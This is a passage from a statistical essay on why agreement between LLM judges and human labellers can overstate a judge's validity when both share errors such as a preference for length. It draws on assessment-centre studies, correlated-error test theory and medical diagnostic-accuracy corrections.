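Researchers who hide an AI evaluator's scores from annotators, as in the *LongDS-Bench* audit, are in the same position. If annotators who don't see the evaluator's verdict agree with it as often as those who do, this suggests only that copying doesn't explain the agreement.

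### Changing who assesses and what counts as success

To test for subtle contamination, researchers need a comparison in which the shared belief varies, such as one that uses assessors who know nothing about the company. Russell and Kuhnert describe a study by Huck and Russell (1989) of a one-day assessment centre that a university ran for managers from nearby firms. The organisers flew in assessors who had advanced training in clinical psychology but did not know the participants' firms or jobs. The organisers sent no results to the firms. The overall rating still correlated 0.26 with supervisors' ratings of performance.

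The assessors could not have achieved this by knowing what each firm rewarded. But Russell and Kuhnert add that the assessors may have held a general stereotype of a manager. If the supervisors held it too, using outside assessors would remove only the shared beliefs specific to each firm.

Gaugler and colleagues found that psychologists made better predictions than managers. This counts against the idea that assessment centres depend on inside knowledge, because managers should understand the company better. However, in every study that used performance ratings as the criterion and reported the type of assessor, the assessors were managers. The psychologists' advantage might therefore partly reflect the criteria used in their studies.

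In a 1999 experiment by Filip Lievens, managers rated candidates more accurately than psychology students did. *Understanding the Assessment Center Process* (Lievens and Klimoski, 2001) explains that accuracy here meant consistency with the organisation's own values and norms, so an assessor who shared the organisation's prejudices would count as accurate.

A better test uses a criterion that isn't an opinion. Russell and Domm assessed retail store managers and found that the overall rating correlated 0.28 with their superiors' appraisals and 0.32 with their stores' net profit. Managers rated 3 or higher earned on average $1,200 more profit in the first quarter of 1989 than those rated 2 or lower. A stereotype that influences appraisals could raise a store's profit only indirectly, for example if the company gave its favourites the better stores, which is a form of opportunity bias. Even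 so, this is some of the strongest evidence that centres detect more than a company's preferences.

### Two studies of police managers

The evidence most often cited for subtle contamination comes from a law enforcement agency. McEvoy and Beatty (1987), in *Unanswered Questions in Assessment Center Research*, followed about 50 managers and found that the assessment centre's ratings of individual dimensions were unrelated to ratings of the same dimensions on the job four years later. They took this result as support for Klimoski and Strickland. Earlier performance ratings also predicted later performance ratings better than the centre did.

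The sample is too small to provide strong evidence. Gaugler and colleagues found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.22 for this kind of criterion. A study of 50 people would detect a correlation of that size on any one dimension only about a third of the time. The result also fits other explanations, such as managerial intelligence, that do not require assessors to measure separate skills. The earlier performance ratings also had an advantage over the centre's ratings, because supervisors who rate the same person at different times may repeat the same bias.

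A later experiment tested directly for the shared bias in 26 experienced assessors and 20 supervisors from a county police department. They all read the same 32 profiles of fictitious people and rated each person's overall performance and prospects of promotion. The profiles varied in three job-relevant skills and in two irrelevant cues, sex and physical attractiveness, and some included a photograph. The analysis used a lens model, which shows how much weight each rater gives to each piece of information.

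Sex and attractiveness did not affect the performance ratings, but attractiveness did affect the promotability ratings. The assessors also weighed the information much as the supervisors did. The researcher concluded that subtle contamination has little effect on the validity of assessment centres.

That conclusion is reasonable for performance ratings and for these two cues. But the experiment did find an effect on promotability, where Klimoski and Strickland would expect one. The experiment may also have made the task too easy. Its profiles described each person's skills, whereas assessors in a real centre have to infer them from behaviour, which leaves more room for an irrelevant impression to influence the ratings.

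Attractiveness alone is unlikely to explain much of the correlation between assessors' ratings and promotion decisions. Lievens and Klimoski describe an experiment by Morrow and colleagues (1990) in which 40 personnel professionals rated simulated candidates for promotion. Attractiveness accounted for 2 percent of the variation in their ratings, a correlation of about 0.14. If it influenced both assessors' ratings and promotion decisions this strongly, and independently of everything else, it would add only about 0.02 (0.14 × 0.14) to the correlation between them. Shared preferences could account for a large part of the correlations in Gaugler and colleagues' table only if they were much stronger than this or there were many of them.

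For non-management jobs, Grant recalls, AT&T's researchers took Bray's advice and validated tests against work samples instead. These measured directly how well people did the required tasks after training. The samples were slow and expensive to build, and they suited jobs with definable tasks, such as installing telephones, much better than they would have suited management.

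## How shared error raises a correlation

The assessment-centre studies did not establish how much of the average correlation of 0.37 came from managerial skill and how much from a taste that assessors and supervisors shared. A simple model shows why the correlation alone can't separate the two. The same model applies to an AI judge and the people whose labels are used to validate it.

### A model with one shared cue

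Suppose a judge and a human score the same set of answers. Let T be an answer's target quality, such as correctness, and let S be a shared cue, such as length. Assume for now that T and S are unrelated, so long answers are correct no more often than short ones. The judge's score J and the human's score H are

J = aT + bS + noise

H = cT + dS + noise

Here a and b measure how strongly the judge responds to quality and to the cue, and c and d measure the same for the human. The two noise terms are unrelated to each other and to T and S. All scores are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the correlation between any two is the average of their product.

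Multiplying J by H gives a term in T², a term in S² and several products of unrelated variables. The unrelated products average to zero, which leaves

r(J,H) = ac + bd

The same steps show that the judge's validity, meaning its correlation with target quality, is a, and that the human's is c. Their agreement is ac + bd, where ac comes from quality and bd comes from the cue, so the spurious share is bd / (ac + bd).

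The cue adds to agreement only if both raters respond to it in the same direction. If the human favours long answers and the judge ignores length, b is zero and the human's preference acts like extra noise, which is Brogden and Taylor's uncorrelated bias. If the human favours length and the judge penalises it, bd is negative and agreement is lower than their shared response to quality alone would produce.

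### Two worlds with the same results

The table compares values for World A, where the judge and the human both respond to quality and length, with values for World B, where they respond only to quality. Two humans with the same c and d but separate noise correlate at c² + d².

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's response to quality (a), its validity | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| Judge's response to the cue (b) | 0.60 | 0 |
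| Human's response to quality (c) | 0.60 | 0.781 |
| Human's response to the cue (d) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge–human correlation (ac + bd) | 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Human–human correlation (c² + d²) | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Spurious share of judge–human agreement | 45% | 0% |

The usual validation study gives correlations of 0.66 and 0.61 in both worlds, but the judge's scores account for 71 percent of the variation in quality in World B and only 36 percent in World A.

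Many other worlds would produce the same two correlations. If T and S swap places in World B, the judge and the humans respond only to length, so the judge's validity is zero, but the correlations are still 0.66 and 0.61. Two correlations can't determine four unknowns, so distinguishing these worlds requires further measurements or assumptions. A second judge of the same kind would hardly help, because two such judges would correlate at 0.72 in World A and 0.71 in World B.

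### When the cue goes with quality

Few real cues are unrelated to quality. Longer answers, for instance, may also be more complete. If T and S have a correlation of p, some of the products that used to average to zero no longer do, and the formula becomes

r(J,H) = ac + bd + p(ad + bc)

With World A's weights and p = 0.3, the correlation rises from 0.66 to about 0.86. The judge's validity also rises, from a to a + bp, or 0.78, because length now carries some information about quality. The human's validity becomes c + dp, or 0.75.

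The new term, p(ad + bc), is the agreement that arises when one rater responds to quality and the other to length. It could count as genuine or spurious. If we count only ac as genuine, 58 percent of the agreement is spurious. If we treat the predictable part of length as a sign of quality, the genuine agreement is the product of the two validities, 0.78 × 0.75, and the spurious part is bd(1 − p²), or 32 percent of the agreement.

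The better definition depends on why length and quality go together. If a complete answer needs more words, a rater who rewards length is using a fair but indirect sign of completeness. But if the strongest model in the sample just happens to be wordy, p is specific to this sample and could disappear when the judge scores other models. The scores J and H are the same in both cases, so we can't choose the definition by calculating anything from them.

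### Correcting for noisy labels

Human labels contain random error, which lowers their correlation with anything else. Researchers often correct for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (Nimon, Zientek and Henson, 2012, *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*). Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from true scores rather than error.

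To estimate a judge's validity, a researcher would correct only for the noise in the human labels and take the human–human correlation as their reliability:

0.66 / √0.61 = 0.845

This is exactly the judge's validity in World B. In World A the calculation also gives 0.845, but the judge's validity is 0.60.

The correction fails in World A because people respond to length consistently. This response contributes to the human–human correlation, so the calculation treats it as true score and removes only the noise. In both worlds, the calculation correctly estimates the judge's correlation with the average rating from an unlimited number of similar people. That average is the target quality in World B, but in World A it is a blend of quality and length that correlates only 0.77 with quality.

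Classical test theory has a name for this problem, correlated errors of measurement. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Nimon and colleagues present a fuller formula, due to Charles (2005), that drops this assumption. If the errors are related only to each other, it reduces to

observed r = true r × √(product of reliabilities) + error r × √(product of error shares)

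In World A, everything in a score except T is error, and error makes up 64 percent of the variance in both the judge's and the human's scores. Their errors correlate at 0.30 / 0.64, or about 0.47. Both sets of scores reflect the same T, so the true correlation is 1, and the formula gives 0.36 + 0.47 × 0.64 = 0.66.

Nimon and colleagues work through a case in which two measures have a true correlation of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.80. Ordinary noise alone would reduce the correlation to 0.40. But the errors correlate at 0.50, and each measure's errors also correlate slightly with the other's true scores, so the observed correlation is 0.58. Spearman's correction raises it to 0.725, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected figure. They also give a real example using average reading and writing scores on the SAT (a US college admissions test) for 13 states, where the correction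 raised the correlation from 0.90 to an impossible 1.33.

*The theory of test validity and correlated errors of measurement* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1977) describes three conditions under which errors are likely to correlate: when people take two tests on the same occasion, when the tests concern the same construct, or when they use the same items. An LLM judge and a human labeller who score the same text for the same quality meet at least the last two.

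Personnel psychologists have disagreed about whether to base the correction on agreement between raters. The correction can be large. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.52 between supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance, and dividing by √0.52 raises a hiring test's validity by 39 percent. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, objected that raters' systematic effects on ratings are not random error and can make the estimated reliability too high or too low. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that correlations between raters provide an index of reliability.

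Worlds A and B suggest that each side is partly right. In both, 0.61 is a fair measure of how repeatable the human scores are. We can use it to infer the judge's validity only when the scores repeat because people are responding to quality.

Repeated errors can also raise reliability coefficients for a judge's own scores. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.7 percent of its verdicts wrong, yet a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the correct ones. Errors scattered at random at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within questions and answers, which kept it at 0.52.

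### Why more raters don't remove the cue

A researcher could instead reduce noise directly by averaging several people's labels. This has the same effect as the correction, but more gradually. The table shows the results when the raters in each world have separate noise but respond the same way to quality and length.

| Human raters averaged | Judge's correlation with the average, both worlds | Validity of the average, World A | Validity of the average, World B |
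|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.845 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The larger panel gives better labels in both worlds, but in World A their validity can never exceed 0.77. Meanwhile, the judge's agreement with the panel rises from 0.66 towards 0.845, although the judge has not changed.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) observed this rise in real data in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Five LLM judges and three human raters scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On "task quality", which covers requirements a rater can check, the average correlation between a judge and a single human was 0.418. The average correlation between a judge and the mean of the three humans was 0.519. The model predicts this rise from the human–human correlation of 0.474 alone: 0.418 / √((1 + 2 × 0.474) / 3) = 0.519.

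The judges' 0.519 isn't directly comparable with the humans' 0.474, because the judges had to match an average, while the humans had the harder task of matching one noisy colleague. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore held out one rater at a time and compared both the judge and that rater with the mean of the other two. On this measure, the judges did slightly worse than the humans. This method makes the comparison with humans fair, but it doesn't remove a cue that all the raters share.

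In *BenGER*, the German law benchmark, the main judge correlated 0.76 with the mean of three reviewers who graded each solution without seeing one another's grades. The standard correction for the mean's reliability, which was 0.84, raises the correlation to about 0.83. This is a reasonable estimate of how well the judge would match a very large panel of similar reviewers, but it estimates how well the judge recognises good legal reasoning only if no irrelevant cue influences both the judge and the reviewers.

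### "As good as another human"

A judge with less random error than a person can exceed human–human agreement, which many researchers treat as a ceiling. In Worlds A and B, a judge could reach a correlation of up to √0.61, or 0.78, with a single human.

The table tests human–human agreement as a standard for replacing a person, using the human raters from World A and four possible replacements.

| Replacement | Validity (a) | Response to the cue (b) | Correlation with a human |
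|---|---|---|---|
| Another human | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| World A's judge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| A judge that relies heavily on length | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A perfect judge | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

The judge that relies heavily on length exceeds the human standard, although it is much less valid than a person. The perfect judge falls just short of the standard because it doesn't share the humans' preference for long answers. The claim that World A's own judge is "as good as another human" happens to be true, but the human has a validity of only 0.60.

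Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the human standard into a formal statistical procedure. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how closely that person and the LLM each match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM matches them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
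3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The LLM wins against that person if its own share is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the LLM's share is 0.80, the person's is 0.85 and ε is 0.15. The LLM's share must exceed 0.70 (0.85 − 0.15), so the LLM wins if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method.

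The procedure improves on a correlation alone because it gives a clear decision, allows for disagreement among people and sets the LLM and the person the same task. But Calderon and colleagues assume that correct labels are unavailable and use the annotators' collective responses in their place. Suppose three annotators mark every long answer correct and every short one incorrect, when half the answers of each length are correct. A judge that also grades by length matches them on every item and passes the test. A judge that grades every answer correctly matches them on only half the items, so its share is 0.50 against their 1.00, and it fails.

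A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), handles the common case in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the LLM's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, an LLM passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10 percent, allowing for sampling error. LLM judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt that had them reason step by step, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

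According to Omar and colleagues, an LLM that passes the test preserves the signal that human annotators share. In World A, that signal includes length. The new test made more correct decisions than earlier ones in their simulations, but these are closer to World B because the simulated annotators see a noisy version of a true label. They intend the test for tasks where human judgement defines the correct label, and it measures the right thing for those tasks.

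The alternative annotator test can still show where a judge grades differently from people. In *BenGER*, with the grade from each task's author as the standard, the main judge won against three of five reviewers on human-written solutions but against none on LLM-written ones. Each reviewer had graded at most 21 solutions, so these results are uncertain, but all six judges tested did worse on the LLM-written solutions. Passing the test on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that a judge would pass on another.

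### How many judges a panel is worth

Some developers use several LLM judges and treat their consensus as stronger evidence than one verdict. It is stronger only to the extent that the judges make different errors, and in Mukherjee and colleagues' data, LLM judges seem to share errors. When rating whether answers were linguistically acceptable, judges correlated with each other at 0.356 and humans correlated with each other at 0.357. If quality were the only thing that any of them shared, judges and humans should also have correlated at about 0.36. They correlated at only 0.207, so the judges, the humans or both also shared something within their own group. This comparison would not reveal a cue that judges and humans all shared equally.

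Statisticians can express such overlap as an effective number of judges. If k judges have equally variable errors, with an average correlation of φ between them, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k times that of a single judge. With n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent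 to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9 percent of them. Using models from different companies didn't make the judges independent, since the three most closely correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two companies.

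Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap in the errors of ten judges, which were five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three newer and much more accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average error correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 votes.

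A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. Hossain and colleagues stress that the number measures lost independent information and does not predict how often the majority will be right. The majority vote of those three models was right on 93 percent of the comparisons, and that of a mixed panel of 11 judges, worth 3.8 votes, was right on 91.5 percent.

The overlap matters more when researchers test for statistical significance. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether one system's responses were better. In one subject area, they found a significant result in 79 percent of the sets when they treated the ten judges' votes as independent, but in only 52 percent when they treated each comparison as one observation.

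The effective number of votes also depends on what counts as an error. In Kohli's sentence tasks, the human majority defines the correct answer, so when a cue misleads most people and most judges, their shared mistake is not counted as an error. Leaving out the biases that most people share makes their errors look more independent than they are, which may inflate Kohli's estimate that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The LLM judges' errors also overlap when the human majority does not set the standard. On a benchmark of paired responses with fixed correct answers, the same nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

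## Shared error in pass/fail labels and in the corrections built on them

The correlation model in the previous section suits scores on a scale, but many AI evaluators return only pass or fail. For these, shared errors are the answers that the judge and the human both mislabel. Medical statisticians have long studied the same problem, because they often check a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Several methods for correcting LLM judges' scores are now based on their formulas.

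### Apparent accuracy against an imperfect label

A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. Calculating either requires knowing which answers are good. Researchers who rely on human labels get apparent sensitivity, which is the share of answers passed by the human that the judge also passes, and apparent specificity, which is the share of answers failed by the human that the judge also fails.

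The gap between apparent and true figures depends partly on whether the judge and the human err together. Their errors are conditionally independent if, among answers of the same true quality, the judge is equally likely to be wrong whether the human is right or wrong. If the judge is more likely to be wrong when the human is wrong, the errors show positive conditional dependence. Covariance measures this dependence. Among good answers, it is the share that both raters pass minus the share they would both pass if their errors were independent.

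In this example, there are 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The judge labels about 80 percent of each kind correctly, and so does the human. The table shows how the 100 good answers divide up at four values of the covariance. The bad answers divide in the same way, so the judge's apparent accuracy is the share of answers on which it agrees with the human.

| Covariance | Both right | Only judge wrong | Only human wrong | Both wrong | Apparent accuracy |
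|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% |
| 0.06 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 74 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 88% |
| 0.16 (the maximum) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The judge is right about 160 of the 200 answers in every row, so its true accuracy is 80 percent. If its errors are independent of the human's, it loses credit for 32 answers that it got right and the human got wrong, and gains credit for 8 that both got wrong. Its measured accuracy is then 68 percent, which is too low. If the two tend to err on the same answers, with an error covariance of 0.10, the judge loses credit for only 12 answers and gains it for 28, so its measured accuracy is 88 percent, which is too high. At a covariance of 0.06, the gains and losses cancel, and the study reports the right figure by luck.

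Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formula. In the notation of this example, it is

apparent sensitivity = [g·s_J·s_H + (1 − g)(1 − t_J)(1 − t_H) + C] / h

where g is the share of good answers, s and t are the sensitivity and specificity of the judge (J) and the human (H), and h is the share of answers that the human passes. C is the average of the covariances among good and bad answers, weighted by how common each kind is. For a covariance of 0.10, the formula gives (0.32 + 0.02 + 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.88.

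As with correlations, shared error can rank judges in the wrong order. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time, with errors independent of the human's, would agree with the human on 74 percent of the answers, and a perfect judge would agree on 80 percent. Both would rank below the less accurate judge with a covariance of 0.10.

A covariance that large requires a strong shared cue. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) found that when a hidden feature of the patient makes two tests err together, the covariance depends on the product of the feature's effects on each test. Suppose that 20 of the 100 good answers are unusually short. To produce a covariance of 0.10, the judge and the human would each have to pass about 96 percent of the other good answers but only 17 percent of the short ones. If each passed 84 percent of the others and 64 percent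 of the short ones, the covariance would be about 0.006, which would raise apparent accuracy by only one point.

The 2017 study likewise found that ignoring dependence usually caused little bias in its statistical models, even when the hidden feature had a moderate effect. Several weak cues could still add up. The biases cancel at a covariance of 0.06, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.375 between the two raters' errors. That is close to the average correlation among Kohli's nine LLM judges, although a judge may share fewer errors with a human than with another LLM.

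### Evidence from medical testing

Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that positively dependent errors can make a new test look either better or worse than it is. Some medical statisticians had argued that such errors would always make it look better. When the new test and the reference test both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and their errors are moderately dependent, the new test's sensitivity looks too low if the disease is rare and too high if it is common. The opposite happens to its specificity.

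In the example above, if the covariance stays at 0.06 but only 20 percent of the answers are good, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 69 percent and its apparent specificity is 85 percent. If 80 percent of the answers are good, the two figures swap. The judge therefore seems too strict with a weak model and too lenient with a strong one, although its true error rates are the same for both.

Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, constructed a numerical example in which correlated errors inflate a new test's apparent sensitivity. The reference test, blood culture, finds only half of typhoid cases but never gives a false positive, and the new test finds 80 percent of cases. Out of 100 people with typhoid, culture detects 50. If the tests err independently, the new test detects 40 of those 50, so its apparent sensitivity is 80 percent,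 which is correct. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid, the new test detects 48 of the 50, and its apparent sensitivity is 96 percent. It still finds only 80 of the 100 cases, because it detects just 32 of the 50 that culture misses.

One plausible cause of such dependence, which Subtil and colleagues mention, is that both tests detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Similarly, an expert and an LLM judge checking chatbot answers for factual errors could both tend to find the obvious errors. If the expert never raises a false alarm but finds only half of the errors, a judge that catches 80 percent of all errors could appear to catch 96 percent when scored against the expert's labels.

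Correlated errors brought the estimate closer to the truth when the reference test was a different one, with a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent. The new test's apparent sensitivity against this reference was 51 percent with independent errors, 67 percent with a correlation of 0.4 and 79 percent with a correlation of 0.7. Storey and colleagues chose these correlations for illustration and say that the real ones are largely unknown.

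### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Developers often want to know what share of a model's answers are good, and an LLM judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of this. Suppose a judge has 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, and half of a model's answers are good. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so its pass rate is 60 percent when the true share is 50 percent.

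Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, remove this bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

estimated share of good answers = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Here p is the judge's pass rate, and s and t are its sensitivity and specificity. In the example, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) gives the correct share, 0.50. Lee and colleagues estimate s and t from a calibration sample, a smaller set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. They also calculate a confidence interval that allows for sampling error in both sets.

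Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true rate, as determined by users' votes, in 95 to 99 percent of trials. Treating human evaluation as the ground truth is reasonable when the target is human preference. If the target is correctness, human errors enter the calibration sample, and the formula uses the judge's error rates measured against those flawed labels instead of its real error rates.

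The next table shows the effect. The judge from the first example correctly grades 80 percent of good answers and 80 percent of bad ones. When it grades a new model whose answers are good 70 percent of the time, it passes 62 percent of that model's answers. Researchers correct this figure with rates estimated from the earlier 200 answers.

| Human labels in the calibration sample | Judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity | Corrected share of good answers |
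|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 70% |
| 20% wrong, independently of the judge | 68% | 83% |
| 20% wrong, covariance 0.06 | 80% | 70% |
| 20% wrong, covariance 0.10 | 88% | 66% |

The formula overcorrects when human errors are independent and undercorrects when they are strongly shared. A rival model with 50 percent good answers would get an estimate of 50 percent in every row, so the new model's true lead of 20 points could appear as 33 or 16. A larger calibration sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

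If researchers instead calibrated the judge on the new model's own answers, the formula would return 62 percent, the share that the human would pass, whatever the covariance. Lee and colleagues show that their method remains unbiased when the share of good answers differs between the calibration sample and the test set, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Imperfect labels limit this advantage, because the judge's apparent error rates then change with the share of good answers even if its real rates do not.

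Other recent corrections rest on the same assumption about people. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the human label "represents the latent truth". Another method, PPI++, starts from the average human label in the calibration sample and uses the judge's scores on a larger set to reduce sampling error. It estimates the share that people would pass, so its target in this example would also be 62 percent.

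Rogan and Gladen's formula can fail even when the labels are correct, if researchers reuse one model's calibration for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison there with shared calibration ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

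A cue such as length could cause this kind of failure, because a judge that favours long answers will make different errors on a wordy model and a terse one. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers. This would help with the judge's bias towards length, but not with labels from people who share that bias.

### Correcting for human error as well

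*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of a limited budget for human labels. In direct auditing, researchers group a model's answers by the confidence it stated, and people check a random sample from each group. In judge-assisted evaluation, researchers use the labels to measure an LLM judge's error rates, then correct its pass rate with a formula equivalent to Rogan and Gladen's.

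Direct auditing often did better. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, 200 well-allocated labels were enough to estimate its accuracy of 80.5 percent with a typical error of about 2.5 points. Even under ideal conditions, using the judge would have required fewer labels than a simple random audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of a judge and a graded model, and for no pair on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images.

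Choi and colleagues treat the human labels as correct in their main analysis. An appendix drops this assumption but requires researchers to know how often people wrongly pass or fail answers. Those error rates are enough to correct a direct audit. For example, if people with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent pass 62 percent of the answers, the true share of passing answers is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 70 percent. Errors that people share with a judge cannot affect this result, because the calculation doesn't use a judge. However, the human error rates are hard to find, because the experts who check the human labels may make the same mistakes.

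For judge-assisted evaluation, Choi and colleagues need a further assumption: the human's errors must be independent of the judge's, given the true quality of the answer. Medical statisticians have used corrections based on this assumption for decades. In 1981 Staquet and colleagues published one for a test whose reference has known error rates:

corrected sensitivity = (j·t_H − b) / (e − N(1 − t_H))

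In the example, N is the number of answers, j is the number the judge passes, e is the number the human passes, and b is the number the judge passes but the human fails. Brenner published a different correction in 1996. The table applies both corrections to the first example, in which the judge's true sensitivity is always 80 percent.

| Covariance | Uncorrected sensitivity | Staquet's correction | Brenner's correction |
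|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 61% |
| 0.06 | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| 0.10 | 88% | 113% | 73% |

Staquet's formula is exact when the errors are independent. When the errors have a covariance of 0.06, it changes a correct estimate to one in which the judge never fails a good answer, and at 0.10 it gives an impossible value. Choi and colleagues' formula gives the same results here. Both formulas count any agreement beyond what independent errors would produce as accuracy on the judge's part.

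*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared Staquet's and Brenner's methods in simulations. When the errors were independent, Staquet's method was accurate unless the disease was very rare or very common, while Brenner's was worse than no correction. When the errors were dependent, both methods failed, especially if the covariance was well above zero. The simulations did not include Brenner's second version of his method, which he designed for positively correlated errors.

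An impossible value is a useful warning of shared error but not a reliable test for it. The formula produces no impossible value at a covariance of 0.06, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that impossible values can also occur when errors are independent.

Researchers may prefer to correct the human labels directly by asking an expert to review every answer on which the judge and the human disagree. Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis, and most discourage it, according to Subtil and colleagues. The expert never sees the answers that the judge and the human both got wrong. With a covariance of 0.10, even a perfect expert would leave all 28 of those errors in place, and the judge's apparent accuracy would rise from 88 to 94 percent, further from the true 80 percent.

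### When repeated checks cannot help

Collecting more opinions on the same label may also leave a bias uncorrected. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) models a quality-control process that starts with one label, which can then be accepted, inspected by another person or AI model, supplemented with a new label, or passed to an arbitrator. A preference for long answers, for example, may persist through all of these steps.

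In their model, the chance that an inspector approves a label depends on whether it is correct and whether a bias favours it. With one set of values, the chances are:

| | No bias | Bias favours the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | 73% | 95% |
| Label is wrong | 27% | 73% |

When bias is twice as strong as an inspector's ability to tell right from wrong, on the model's scale, the inspector approves a wrong label with bias exactly as often as a correct label without it. Yang and colleagues call this aliasing.

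Suppose a label has an even chance of being correct, and seven out of ten inspectors approve it. Someone who ignores the bias and treats the verdicts as independent will raise the probability that the label is correct to 98 percent. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, further inspections will tend to push that probability closer to 100 percent. Yang and colleagues prove that this false certainty arises whenever the bias is stronger than the inspectors' ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones, so it doesn't require exact aliasing.

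Allowing for the bias prevents false certainty but does not establish whether the label is correct. Suppose the label initially had a 60 percent chance of being correct and the bias had a 30 percent chance of being present. Repeated inspections can rule out the combinations with approval rates of 27 and 95 percent. They can't distinguish a correct label without the bias, which had an initial probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, from an incorrect label with the bias, which had an initial probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The probability that the label is correct therefore settles at 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or 78 percent, however many inspections follow.

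Exact aliasing is a special case. In other cases, enough inspections could distinguish the two explanations, but only for someone who knows how strong the bias and the inspectors' judgement are. Yang and colleagues assume these values are known, but in a validation study they usually are not. Each inspection also provides very little information close to the aliasing point.

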